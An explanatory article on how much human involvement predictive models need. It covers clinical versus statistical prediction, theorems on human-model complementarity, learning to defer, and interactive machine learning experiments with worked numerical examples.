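# How much human involvement predictive models need, and how to test whether users understand them

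## Where people enter a predictive model, and what it means to understand one

Predictive analytics means fitting a model to past data to forecast or classify new cases. Grocery chains use it to decide which coupons to send each customer, and public health agencies use it to estimate how much illness to expect. The model may be a short formula or a neural network with millions of parameters, but both turn facts about a case into a number or a category.

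People can affect a predictive model in two ways. They can steer it during construction by changing its inputs, labels, parameters or constraints, or override it in use by replacing or adjusting a finished prediction. "Human-in-the-loop" covers both. It is an open question how much of either is wise, because human input can improve a model or make it worse, and people who do not understand the model will struggle to tell which they are doing.

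The demand for human involvement grew partly out of well-known failures. *The State-of-the-Art in Predictive Visual Analytics* (Lu, Garcia and colleagues, 2017) cites Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate cases of flu-like illness from how often people searched for certain words. Google claimed the model was 97% accurate. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that it was predicting more than twice as many cases as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had reported.

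### The five steps of building a model

A hospital might want to predict which patients will return within a month of going home, so that nurses can call those most at risk. Lu and colleagues split this kind of work into five steps: data preprocessing, feature engineering, modelling, result exploration and model selection, and validation.

Preprocessing means getting the records into usable shape. Software can find duplicates, convert codes and fill gaps by rule, but a person has to decide what counts as a readmission. A planned return for chemotherapy, for example, may not be a failure the hospital wanted to prevent. The decision changes the labels, which every later step depends on. A person also has to decide which patients belong in the data. COQUITO, one system in the survey, lets an analyst select patients by refining queries on a screen.

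A feature is a single input to the model, such as age or the number of admissions in the past year. A machine can rank several hundred candidate features by how closely each is associated with readmission and drop redundant ones. A person may know things that the ranking leaves out, for example that one diagnosis code reflects a billing habit or that patients who live alone tend to come back. A system called INFUSE shows how well each candidate feature performed and lets the user choose a subset. Few of the systems in the survey helped users create new features, although a ward nurse could probably contribute most there.

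In the modelling step, an algorithm sets the model's parameters to match the past cases. If the hospital chooses a decision tree (a series of questions that sorts patients into groups), the software can pick every question for accuracy, or a person can build the tree by hand. BaobabView, another of the surveyed systems, lets users build the tree themselves by choosing where each branch splits and by pruning and merging branches. The hospital also has to weigh two kinds of error, missing a patient who comes back and telephoning one who would have stayed well. It must decide how many of one it would accept to avoid the other, because no algorithm can make that decision alone.

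The next step is to compare the candidate models. Software computes the scores, and a person decides which score matters. Precision is the share of flagged patients who did return, and recall is the share of returning patients whom the model flagged. A hospital with two nurses making phone calls may care about precision, while one with twenty may care about recall. People can also look for patterns in the errors, such as poor predictions for patients who leave for a care home. A tool called Prospector lets users change one fact about a patient and see how the predicted probability changes.

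In the last step, validation, the hospital runs the chosen model on patients whose records were not used in the first four steps. The arithmetic is mechanical, but people still have to choose those patients, decide in advance how well the model must perform, and accept the result.

### Held-out data and overfitting

Training data are the records an algorithm uses to set a model's parameters. A flexible enough model can match them almost perfectly, including their chance patterns. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores every past patient with the outcome. It makes no errors on the training data but cannot make a prediction for a patient who isn't in the table. Overfitting is the milder and much more common version, in which a model fits quirks of the training cases that will not recur. The sign of overfitting is that the model makes few errors on training patients but many on new ones.

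To see the gap, analysts keep some cases, called held-out data, out of model building and measure the model's accuracy on them. For choices made during building, such as which features to keep, analysts often use cross-validation. They split the training data into several parts, fit the model on all but one, score it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. This lets them save the held-out data for the final accuracy measurement.

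Held-out data becomes a less reliable check the more it is used. Suppose an analyst tries twenty equally good models on the same held-out patients. One will score highest by luck, and that score will overstate how well it predicts. The same thing happens when a person repeatedly adjusts a model after seeing the held-out result, since each round carries a little information from the held-out cases into the model. Lu and colleagues therefore allow users to return from validation to earlier steps only in a shallow way, so that testing and training data stay separate.

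Human adjustments alone can overfit a model. In many of the systems that Lu and colleagues surveyed, users could keep adjusting the model until its output matched their expectations. Lu and colleagues call this dangerous because it lets users build their own biases into the model. A doctor who works this way is fitting the model to an expectation, which can only be tested on cases the doctor has not seen.

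Even a clean score on held-out data is evidence only about cases like those in the data. If the held-out patients came from the same hospital in the same years as the training patients, the score is weak evidence about a different hospital, or about the same one five years later. Models therefore also need user-side validation, which means checking, where the model is used, what its users add to it and how well it works on their own cases. For example, a hospital that buys a readmission model would score it on its own recent patients before relying on it. If doctors then relabel records or change the features, the hospital would keep both versions of the model and compare them on the same unseen patients. If nurses override predictions, the hospital would record both the original prediction and the override, and later check which was right.

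### A scale for how far to automate

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes how much of a job a machine does by separating four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. An older scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, had ten levels on a single line. A single line suits the hospital badly because its software might do all of the analysis but make none of the phone calls.

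| Function | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A nurse asks the patient about past admissions and types in the answers | Software collects every patient's record overnight |
| Analysis | A doctor judges the risk from the chart | The model computes a risk for everyone on the ward |
| Choice | A nurse decides whom to call, with the risks as one consideration | Software draws up the call list and nobody can change it |
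| Action | The nurse makes the call | An automated call goes out |

Most of the argument about overrides concerns the middle of the "choice" row. The software might propose a patient and wait for a nurse to approve, or it might put the patient on the list unless a nurse objects by noon. Both arrangements keep a person in the loop, but if the nurse is too busy to respond, the patient is added to the list only under the second.

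Parasuraman and colleagues choose among levels of automation by first considering how each level affects people's workload, understanding of the situation, complacency, and loss of skills they no longer practise. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong decision would be. Skill loss matters particularly for overrides, because a nurse who has not estimated a patient's risk unaided for two years may no longer notice when the model's estimate is absurd.

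The scale is more useful for describing automation than for predicting how people will behave with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automated systems, agree with an earlier critic that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex settings, and that the models' predictions differ frustratingly from real-life observations. The scale also describes a system in operation, so it is little help in identifying who chose the features or defined a readmission. The five steps cover those decisions better.

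### What researchers had built by 2017

Lu and colleagues reviewed research in visual analytics, which combines computation with interactive charts, to find out which of these steps software let users take part in. They started with 6,144 papers published since 2010 in the main visualization journals and conferences and cut them to 580 by keyword and venue. Three of the team then read every abstract. After following up citations, they had 72 papers on systems that help people make predictions.

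Of the 72 papers, 32 supported an interaction that the survey calls "shepherd", meaning that the user could guide the modelling process. Users could do this directly, such as by setting the number of groups into which an algorithm sorts the data, or indirectly, such as by dragging two points closer together on a chart so that the software revises its measure of similarity. The count slightly overstates model steering because it also includes what-if probing like Prospector's, which leaves the model unchanged. Twenty-four of the 32 papers dealt with the modelling step itself.

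Only 18 of the 72 supported validation. The others often reported a simple performance figure or relied on a case study, in which someone tries the system on an example and describes what they found. Some tests were more demanding. The BaobabView paper compared its hand-built trees with those of a standard automatic algorithm on a separate evaluation set. In a 2013 contest, teams used their systems over 23 weeks to forecast the box-office revenue and ratings of films that had not yet opened, so the test outcomes could not have leaked into the models.

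These numbers describe research prototypes from one academic community and are nearly a decade old. They count what a system allowed people to do and don't measure whether it helped. Still, they show that researchers had put more work into letting people change models than into checking the changes.

Lu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of expert knowledge that people could contribute, in decreasing order of exactness. Taxonomic knowledge is enough to put a case in its correct class, as when a doctor sees that a "readmission" was a scheduled scan and relabels it. Relational knowledge is about which cases are similar, as when a doctor recognizes that two patients are alike even if their codes suggest otherwise. The surveyed systems used this kind most. Germane knowledge is a sense of what is relevant, built up through experience and hard to put into words. People use it to set thresholds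 or discard outliers. Hazy knowledge is a feeling of satisfaction or dissatisfaction with how an analysis is going.

The vaguer a person's contribution, the more it needs validation on held-out data, though the survey does not put it this way. A colleague can check a relabelled record against the patient's chart, but can check a feeling that the model is "going in the right direction" only by measuring its effect on accuracy.

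The survey also sorts users into three types. Domain experts know their field but generally not modelling, and most of the systems were for them. Modelling experts know how prediction works in general but not the particular application. End-users have neither kind of expertise, and may not want it. In the hospital, these might be the ward doctor, the statistician, and a clerk who works through the call list. Lu and colleagues left open whether all three should have the same control over a model.

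Their larger worry was that people can bring bias into a model in the same way they bring expertise. A doctor who believes that a certain group of patients ignores advice can write that belief into the features or the labels, and the model will reproduce it in its predictions. Prompted by a forecasting experiment in which people often worsened an algorithm's forecasts by adjusting them, they asked, "How much human-in-the-loop is the right amount?" They didn't give an amount, but argued that finding one would require validation on the user side and methods for measuring how well a user understands the model.

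### What there is to understand

Gleicher, one of the survey's co-authors, had already tried to break that second requirement into parts. His paper *A Framework for Considering Comprehensibility in Modeling* (2016) defines comprehensibility as stakeholders' ability to understand relevant aspects of the modelling process. It organises the subject around five questions: who is trying to comprehend, why, where in the process, how others can help them, and how to measure whether they have succeeded.

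Who needs to understand a model, why, and at what stage all vary widely. Gleicher's talk on the same framework, *Towards Comprehensible Modeling*, lists developers, data scientists, domain experts, audiences and the subjects of the data among those who may need to understand. Their reasons include improving the model's performance, building trust, acting on the result and convincing somebody else. The stages range from identifying the problem to disseminating the findings, starting well before the five steps above and ending well after them. Because there are so many combinations, Gleicher doubts that any single approach will be best.

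The talk separates two ways to help people understand a model, looking inside it and looking at its outcomes. A short points score is easy to look inside, but simple models can express less and are less likely to be accurate. An earlier talk, *Towards Comprehensible (Predictive) Modeling* (Gleicher, 2014), gives two alternatives to a simpler model: better explanations or pictures of an existing one, and designing the model and its visual display together. Looking at outcomes means going through the validation results case by case instead of reducing them to one number.

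Comprehension is a user's demonstrated ability to say or predict what a model does and when it fails. This is a stricter standard than a user's sense of having understood, and measurement requires it. A nurse who finds the readmission model perfectly clear but cannot say which of two patients it would flag does not comprehend it in this sense.

People can also understand different things about a model. Suppose the hospital's model adds two points for each admission in the past year, three for heart failure and one for living alone, and flags patients who score five or more. A patient with heart failure and one recent admission scores five. A nurse understands this one prediction if they can say that these two facts produced the flag, and that without the admission the patient would have scored three and not been flagged.

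Understanding the whole model requires knowing more. The nurse would have to know that age has no effect on the score, and that someone without heart failure can still score five by having two admissions and living alone. She could learn this in a minute by studying the points score. Nobody can understand a large neural network by reading its parameters, so people have to rely on approximate descriptions of how it behaves.

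Understanding a model also includes knowing its limits. Suppose the hospital's records omit admissions to other hospitals. A patient with heart failure and two recent stays at another hospital should score seven but scores three, so no nurse calls. Someone could recite the formula and calculate every score correctly without suspecting this, because the fault is in the data preparation and isn't visible in the formula. Yet it may be the most useful thing to know about the model for a nurse who must decide when to override it. A patient who asks why the hospital keeps calling, however, needs only the reasons for a single score.

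Researchers therefore need different tests for different kinds of understanding. Asking people to predict the model's output for a new patient can show whether they understand the formula. To find out whether people know the model's limits, researchers have to include patients for whom the model is wrong and ask people to identify them.

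## Theory: when a person can improve on a model

People were arguing about when to overrule a formula long before machine learning. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of forecasting from facts about a person. An expert can weigh the facts in their head, or a clerk can put them into a formula fitted to past cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and the formulas nearly always did at least as well as the experts.

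Later research had similar results. According to Meehl's 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician. Aegisdottir (2006) pooled 67 studies and found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous group. Formulas are therefore consistently more accurate, but not by an enormous margin.

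Some psychologists thought the comparison was misconceived. Meehl quotes Gordon Allport, who argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. He has his own history, and an expert who understood it could do better than the group's average. That may be true, but the expert has to understand each delinquent's history well enough to be right more than 80% of the time, because someone who predicts "will reoffend" for all of them will already be right that often.

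### The broken leg

Meehl accepted one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anybody sensible would drop the formula's forecast. Its designers left out broken legs because such injuries are too rare to show up in the data. The philosophers Bishop and Trout, who think experts should sometimes defer to very simple formulas, claim only that formulas match or beat experts "when based on the same evidence", and here the person has evidence that the formula lacks.

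Few real cases are so clear. A nurse may learn that a patient's daughter has moved in to help and want to lower the patient's predicted risk of readmission. She has to be right that the model doesn't already account for this help, that the help lowers the risk, and that it does so by enough to change the prediction. When the prediction is a yes or a no, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so her overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

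*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns this into a theorem about complementarity, which means that a person with a model does better than either alone. The theorem assumes that when the person and the model agree, the final decision is the one they agree on. The pair then achieves complementarity exactly when, in their disagreements, the person is usually right if the final decision follows the person, and the model is usually right if it follows the model. This condition nearly restates the definition of complementarity, so a hospital can't use it to predict whether overrides will help, but the hospital can check whether it holds by counting how often the final decision was right in each of these two cases.

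Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer (simulated in five of the seven), and then made a final diagnosis. In three studies, the final diagnoses were more accurate than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the AI's answers. In all three, the clinicians alone had been at least as accurate as the AI. In one of the other four studies, where this did not happen, radiologists read knee scans. They kept their own answer despite the AI's disagreement in 440 readings and were right in only 202 of them. The AI alone was right 80% of the time, and the radiologists with the AI 77%.

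Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in the four failures, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of the disagreements, so excessive deference wasn't the main problem. The simpler explanation seems to be that they kept their own answer too often. A model that is more accurate overall must also be right in most of the disagreements, so a person who usually keeps their first answer will do worse than the model alone.

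### Choosing the facts and adding them up

Experts predict less accurately than formulas even though they know their subject well. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that this is because experts are good at picking out which facts matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them.

If that is right, a formula should do well with the experts' variables even when nobody has fitted its weights to data. Dawes called such formulas "improper". The simplest puts all the variables on a common scale and weights them equally. Dawes presented evidence that even improper formulas beat clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome.

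His best-known example predicts whether a couple is happy by comparing how often they have sex with how often they argue. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The samples are tiny, although later small studies found the same pattern. Somebody had to know that these two things mattered, but the prediction then took only subtraction.

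Equal weights work because moderate changes in the weights often make little difference. For example, if two inputs are on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.5, a formula that weights them equally and one that gives the first twice the weight of the second produce scores with a correlation of 0.98. The two formulas therefore rank people almost identically. A formula also gives the same facts the same score every time, while a tired doctor may not.

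Dawes's division of labour suggests that steering a model works better than overriding it. A nurse who has noticed that patients who live alone tend to be readmitted would do better to have "lives alone" added to the model as an input than to raise each such patient's risk by hand. This only works for facts that recur often enough to become inputs, so the person looking at the case still has to account for rare ones like the broken leg.

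### What averaging two forecasts can gain

People often adjust a model's forecast part of the way towards their own. This amounts to taking a weighted average, and it can help even if the person is less accurate than the model, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

Suppose a hospital forecasts how many emergency patients will arrive each day. The model's errors have a typical size (standard deviation) of s_m, and an experienced nurse's errors have a larger typical size of s_h. Both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The correlation between the errors is r, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. If the nurse's forecast gets weight w and the model's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is:

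(1 − w)²·s_m² + w²·s_h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_m·s_h

At w = 0 the hospital is using the model alone. The slope of the variance there is 2(r·s_m·s_h − s_m²), so a little weight on the nurse reduces the error only if r is below s_m/s_h. Setting the slope to zero gives the best weight:

w = (s_m² − r·s_m·s_h) / (s_m² + s_h² − 2r·s_m·s_h)

If the model's typical error is 10 patients and the nurse's is 15, the nurse can help only when r is below 0.67.

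| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight on the nurse | Error at that weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.35 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | just under 10 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.9 |

If the nurse's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the model's, giving her forecast a weight of 0.23 lowers the error from 10 to 9.3. Any weight above 0.47, including an equal weighting, makes the combination worse than the model alone. The information she uses may matter more than her accuracy. If she studies the same records as the model, she will tend to make the same mistakes, so a slightly worse forecaster who talks to the ambulance crews could add more.

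If the hospital rules out negative weights, the nurse adds nothing at a correlation of 0.8. The formula gives the nurse's forecast a weight of −0.24, which means that when the nurse forecasts more patients than the model, the hospital should forecast fewer than the model. This would cut the error to 9.8, but the hospital would have to be very sure of the correlation to use a negative weight.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models a person deciding whether to use an AI's forecast without knowing how closely it tracks the truth. Someone who knew this could benefit from any forecast that carried new information, but this person needs a rule that is safe for every level of AI quality they consider possible. Such a rule exists if the AI's forecast has some minimum positive relation to the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's.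 If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be good enough, or the person's own forecast noisy enough, to make up for the correlation.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between the errors in people's forecasts and those of two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions drawn from prediction markets and data series, and 0.22 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Some of the correlation on ForecastBench is unavoidable, because every forecaster errs in the same direction when something happens that nobody could foresee.

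Prompts meant to make the models' errors more useful, for example by asking for contrarian reasoning, made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. In that case, which used the survey experiments, optimally recalibrating the human forecasts alone halved the mean squared error from 0.0104 to 0.0052. Adding the model's forecasts reduced it further to 0.0049.

### Different strengths on different cases

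A fixed weight treats every case alike, but a doctor may be better than a model with some patients and worse with others. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into kinds, each with its own average error for the person and for the algorithm. They assume that within each kind, the combined error lies between those two averages. This excludes the cancelling of errors that makes averaging work, so any gain has to come from relying more on whichever of the two is more accurate for each kind of case. Under this assumption, they prove that a fixed weight never achieves complementarity. The fixed weight of 0.23 achieved it above because errors could cancel.

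In their example, doctors grading a disease from 0 to 5 are off by 0.75 on average, and an algorithm is off by 0.5. Patients are of two equally common kinds, A and B.

| Kind of patient | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctor | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The combination is better than the algorithm because the doctor defers more on A and less on B, and because the two differ so much. Donahue and colleagues also give a milder case, in which the doctor's errors on A and B are 1.0 and 0.5 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. Their average errors are unchanged, but the same weights now give an average error of 0.53, which is worse than the algorithm alone. If the doctor gets the weights backwards, with 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, the average error is 0.79,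 worse than either the doctor or the algorithm alone.

They also give the exact condition for improving on the algorithm. The covariance between the doctor's weight and the doctor's relative advantage must exceed the doctor's average weight times the gap between the doctor's and the algorithm's average errors. That product, here 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, is roughly the error added by listening to the less accurate party. In the table the covariance is 0.175, and the difference of 0.05 is exactly the improvement over the algorithm. In the milder case the covariance is only 0.1, which is too low.

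A person and a model can't complement each other in this way if one is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. So as a model improves on the cases where it used to be weak, even a very skilled person has less to add.

Donahue and colleagues also prove that complementarity cannot make every kind of patient better off than with the doctor alone. In the table, the error for A patients falls from 1.15 to 0.44 while the error for B patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. The gap between the two groups almost disappears, which may be fairer. But if the B patients mostly belong to one ethnic group, improving the average has meant worse care for that group.

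### Why no combining rule is safe everywhere

Doctors can't always tell which kind of case they have. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that it isn't safe to rely instead on whichever is more confident, the doctor or the model, even when both are calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 90% chance happen 90% of the time.

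The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or a no. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse in some setting than the least accurate party. As an imaginary example, a model and a nurse forecast readmissions at two hospitals with 150 patients each.

| Model's forecast | Nurse's forecast | Patients | Readmitted in the first hospital | Readmitted in the second hospital |
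|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The model and the nurse are both calibrated in both hospitals, and either alone would be right about 120 patients in each. Averaging the two probabilities flags all 20 disputed patients, and is right about 110 patients in the first hospital and 130 in the second. Using the more confident forecast gives the same results. A rule that flags patients only when both forecasts are above half is right about 130 in the first hospital and 110 in the second. Since the forecasts are identical in the two hospitals, staff could not choose the right rule from the forecasts alone. They would need records of both forecasts alongside what happened to each patient.

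The theorem sets a strict standard, because a rule fails if it does badly in any conceivable setting, while a hospital only needs a rule that works in its own. The theorem also assumes that the rule receives only the probabilities and that both kinds of error count equally. It therefore shows that calibration alone cannot guarantee that people and models combine well, not that they usually combine badly. Independent errors would help, as they do when many jurors vote, but a nurse and a model that use the same chart are unlikely to make them.

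The one exception is a case like the broken leg, where the second party is certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A rule can then safely let the second party overrule the first. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because a nurse who is right in 95% of such cases overall may be right in far fewer of those where the model disagrees with her. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main responsibility and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes. This requires people whose certainty is justified, and people can feel certain when they are wrong.

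### Letting software assign the cases

In learning to defer, a system uses past records to decide whether to make a prediction itself or pass the case to a person. Its developers need past cases with the outcome and the person's judgement of each. They use these to fit a predictive model and a second component that estimates whether the model or the person is more likely to be wrong. For each new case, the system compares the model's expected error with the person's expected error plus the cost of the person's time, and chooses the option with the lower total. Developers can also train both components together, so that training favours the model's accuracy on cases that people find difficult.

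For the A and B patients in the table from Donahue and colleagues, a perfect system would send every A patient to the algorithm and every B patient to the doctor. The average error would be 0.275, compared with 0.45 if the two judgements were blended, and B patients would be no worse off than with the doctor alone.

Real systems have to estimate the assignment, and Campagner and colleagues cite a result that finding the best one is computationally infeasible in general. The records also go out of date. Once the system is running, nurses no longer judge the cases it handles itself. The hospital therefore stops learning how well they would have done on those cases, and the nurses lose practice.

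A more basic problem is that the software assigns cases using only the facts it has. In its data, the professor with the broken leg looks like any other keen filmgoer, so the system would keep his case and nobody who knew about the leg would see it. Learning to defer can find kinds of case where the model is weak, but it can't find one-off exceptions, so staff need a way to take those cases back.

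### Reasons other than accuracy

All of these results take accuracy as the aim. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) objects that a person and a model can achieve complementarity when both perform poorly, as long as they do less badly together. They can also achieve it while undermining accountability or patients' trust, or while staff spend so long monitoring the software that the gain isn't worth it. A hospital might also involve people even if this reduces accuracy, so that somebody is accountable for decisions, so that patients can contest them, or because patients have not consented to being judged by a machine.

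How good these reasons are depends partly on how much accuracy is lost. In the forecasting example with a correlation of 0.3, giving the nurse an equal say raises the typical error from 10 patients to 10.2, while letting her replace the model's forecast with her own raises it to 15. A hospital could reasonably accept the smaller increase to have a person share responsibility, but the larger one would be hard to defend to patients who waited for hours because there were too few staff. Dawes also argued against ethical objections to using formulas for important social decisions, and the people harmed by avoidable errors have an ethical claim too. The hospital can't weigh these considerations until it has measured how much accuracy it is giving up.

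Accountability requires a person who could have decided otherwise. A nurse who has to approve 200 predictions an hour has 18 seconds for each, so she can be blamed for a bad decision but has little control over it. The hospital could instead hold managers responsible for choosing the model, setting its threshold and defining what counts as a readmission. They control those decisions, and holding them responsible doesn't require anyone to adjust individual predictions.

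Contestability is easier to justify because letting patients appeal may not reduce accuracy. Patients know things about themselves that aren't in their records, so an appeal is one way for the hospital to learn a fact that should change the prediction. Staff need to review only the disputed cases. But patients can appeal only if they know that a model was involved, and those who don't complain get no benefit.

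Consent can justify a loss of accuracy when the patient is the one it affects. A patient who prefers a doctor's judgement to a more accurate score can make that choice, provided they know how much accuracy they are giving up. Consent is a weaker justification when the errors affect other people. If the nurses have time for only ten calls, one patient's preference for a worse forecast may mean that another patient misses a call they needed.

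## Experiments in which people help to build the model

Dawes's argument suggests that people can help more by steering a model than by overriding it. Researchers have studied steering through interactive machine learning, which Jiang, Liu and Chen (2018) describe as a cycle in *Recent Research Advances on Interactive Machine Learning*. The software displays the data and the model's current results, and the user studies them and gives feedback. The software then uses the feedback to update the model, and the cycle repeats. Users can change a label, change the set of features, or add a constraint, such as a rule that a certain word must always count towards a certain category.

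### One cycle with a text classifier

Suppose someone has sorted 20 emails into two folders, ten about hockey and ten about baseball, and wants software to sort the rest. A simple method for this is naive Bayes. For each folder, it multiplies the folder's share of the sorted emails by the probability of finding each of the new email's words in that folder, then picks the folder with the larger product. To estimate a word's probability, it counts how often the word appears in the folder, adds one so that no probability is zero, and divides by the sum of these adjusted counts for all the words.

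In this example the software looks at only four words.

| Word | Count in hockey | Count in baseball | Probability in hockey | Probability in baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| puck | 6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| inning | 0 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| tickets | 3 | 11 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tuesday | 7 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

A new email about baseball contains "inning" and "Tuesday". The folders are the same size, so only the words matter. Multiplying the probabilities of the two words gives 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 for hockey and 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 for baseball, so the model gives hockey a 57% chance. If the software displays the table, the user can see that the model got this email wrong because "Tuesday" is eight times as likely to appear in a hockey email, which outweighs "inning".

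The user could move the email to the baseball folder, which changes a label, or delete "Tuesday" from the list of words, which changes the features. Either edit corrects this email's classification after the model is refitted, but the two edits have different effects on another email that contains "tickets" and "Tuesday".

| Version of the model | Email with "inning" and "Tuesday" | Email with "tickets" and "Tuesday" |
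|---|---|---|
| Original | Hockey, 57% | Hockey, 73% |
| After moving the first email | Baseball, 61% | Hockey, 59% |
| After deleting "Tuesday" | Baseball, 79% | Baseball, 65% |

After the user moves the email, "Tuesday" still favours hockey by more than four to one. Deleting the word removes its influence completely, which is an improvement if the hockey emails mentioned Tuesday by coincidence. But if the hockey club meets on Tuesdays, the second email was probably about hockey and the user has replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one. The email that prompted the edit can't show which of these is true, so the user would have to try both versions on other emails.

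### Correcting a classifier that explains itself

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built EluciDebug, a system that looks like an email program and uses naive Bayes to sort messages into folders (*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, 2015). Beside each message, it displays the words that affected the prediction. A word's colour shows which folder it favours, and its size shows how strongly. A bar chart shows how many messages each folder holds, because those numbers also affect the prediction. Users can add words, remove them or change their importance, and these changes go into the same formula as the word counts.

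Kulesza and colleagues compared EluciDebug with a traditional system that did not explain its predictions. EluciDebug increased participants' understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The second figure is a best case, and it does not show that the final model was more accurate. EluciDebug provided both explanations and new ways to edit the model, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

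The task was especially well suited to human input. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants emails from her colleague Bob to go to different folders depending on whether they mention hockey or a current project. The hockey season may be over before she has enough of Bob's emails to train a model, but she can tell the software immediately which words matter. She also decides what counts as a correct answer, because it is her mailbox. A doctor who edits a readmission model can't decide this, because whether patients return doesn't depend on what the doctor believes.

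People did worse when the right answer did not depend on their own preferences. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019), people edited the features of a sentiment classifier, a model that labels texts as positive or negative. Wu and colleagues found, through experiments with people and computer simulations, that on average the edits did not improve the model and could make it less accurate on new texts because of overfitting.

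They focus on how such tools encourage local decisions. A user sees a mistake and changes the feature that seems responsible, for example by deleting "Tuesday", but the change affects every text that contains the feature. Even if there was no improvement on average, some edits may have helped while others did harm, in which case the difficulty is telling them apart.

### Drawing a decision tree by hand

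People can also build the whole model themselves. In *Interactive machine learning* (2001), Ware and colleagues let users construct decision trees on a simple two-dimensional display, with no help from a learning algorithm. Even users who knew little about the subject could often build good classifiers. Users did well when a few features were enough for a good prediction, but standard algorithms did better when many features interacted.

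An extreme example shows why interactions are hard to see. Suppose patients return to hospital whenever an odd number of three facts about them are true, and each fact is true of half the patients, independently of the others. On a chart of any two facts, half the patients in every group return, so the chart shows no pattern. Only someone who considers all three facts together can see the pattern, and with 50 facts about each patient there are 19,600 sets of three. Software can check them all, but it needs enough data to tell real patterns from coincidences.

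Ware and colleagues also constructed an artificial problem in which an "expert user" could use domain knowledge to build a much more accurate model than the algorithms did. This proves that such cases can exist, but because the researchers designed the problem themselves, it doesn't show how common such cases are.

*An Analysis of Machine- and Human-Analytics in Classification* (Tam, Kothari and Chen, 2017) compared decision trees for identifying types of chart. A researcher on the team built one, and two standard algorithms, C4.5 and CART, built others. The team collected 196 pictures of charts from the internet, 49 each of bubble charts, treemaps, parallel coordinates and bar graphs. Software measured 222 features of each picture, such as its size, background colour and the arrangement of any circles.

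The researcher worked from a display with one vertical axis for each feature and a coloured line for each picture. At each branch of the tree, the researcher usually inspected 5 to 20 features before choosing one and deciding where to split it. Tam and colleagues repeated the contest with a large training set, a small one, and one with 60% of the bubble charts removed.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Person | C4.5 | CART |
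|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | 60 | 70.0% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| 60 | 136 | 69.1% | 62.5% | 66.2% |
| 136, less 60% of the bubble charts | 60 | 71.7% | 61.7% | 51.7% |

The researcher's accuracy hardly changed, while the algorithms became less accurate when they had less training data. The researcher led by one picture with the large training set, and by 6 pictures over C4.5 and 12 over CART when the bubble charts were missing.

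A small training set can mislead an algorithm that searches many features, because some of them will separate the categories by luck. Suppose a branch of the tree contains ten pictures, five of each of two types. A meaningless feature has a 1 in 126 chance of ranking all five of one type above all five of the other. Among 222 independent meaningless features, there is an 83% chance that at least one will separate the types this way. With 20 pictures, ten of each type, that chance falls to about 0.2%. A person can reject a feature that separates the pictures perfectly but has no plausible connection with the type of chart.

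These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. One member of the research team built all three trees and used C4.5's ranking of the features to decide which to inspect first, so the experiment compared C4.5 alone with a person who had used its output. Single decision trees are also a fairly weak baseline, because methods that combine many trees are often more accurate.

### Measuring what people know beyond the data

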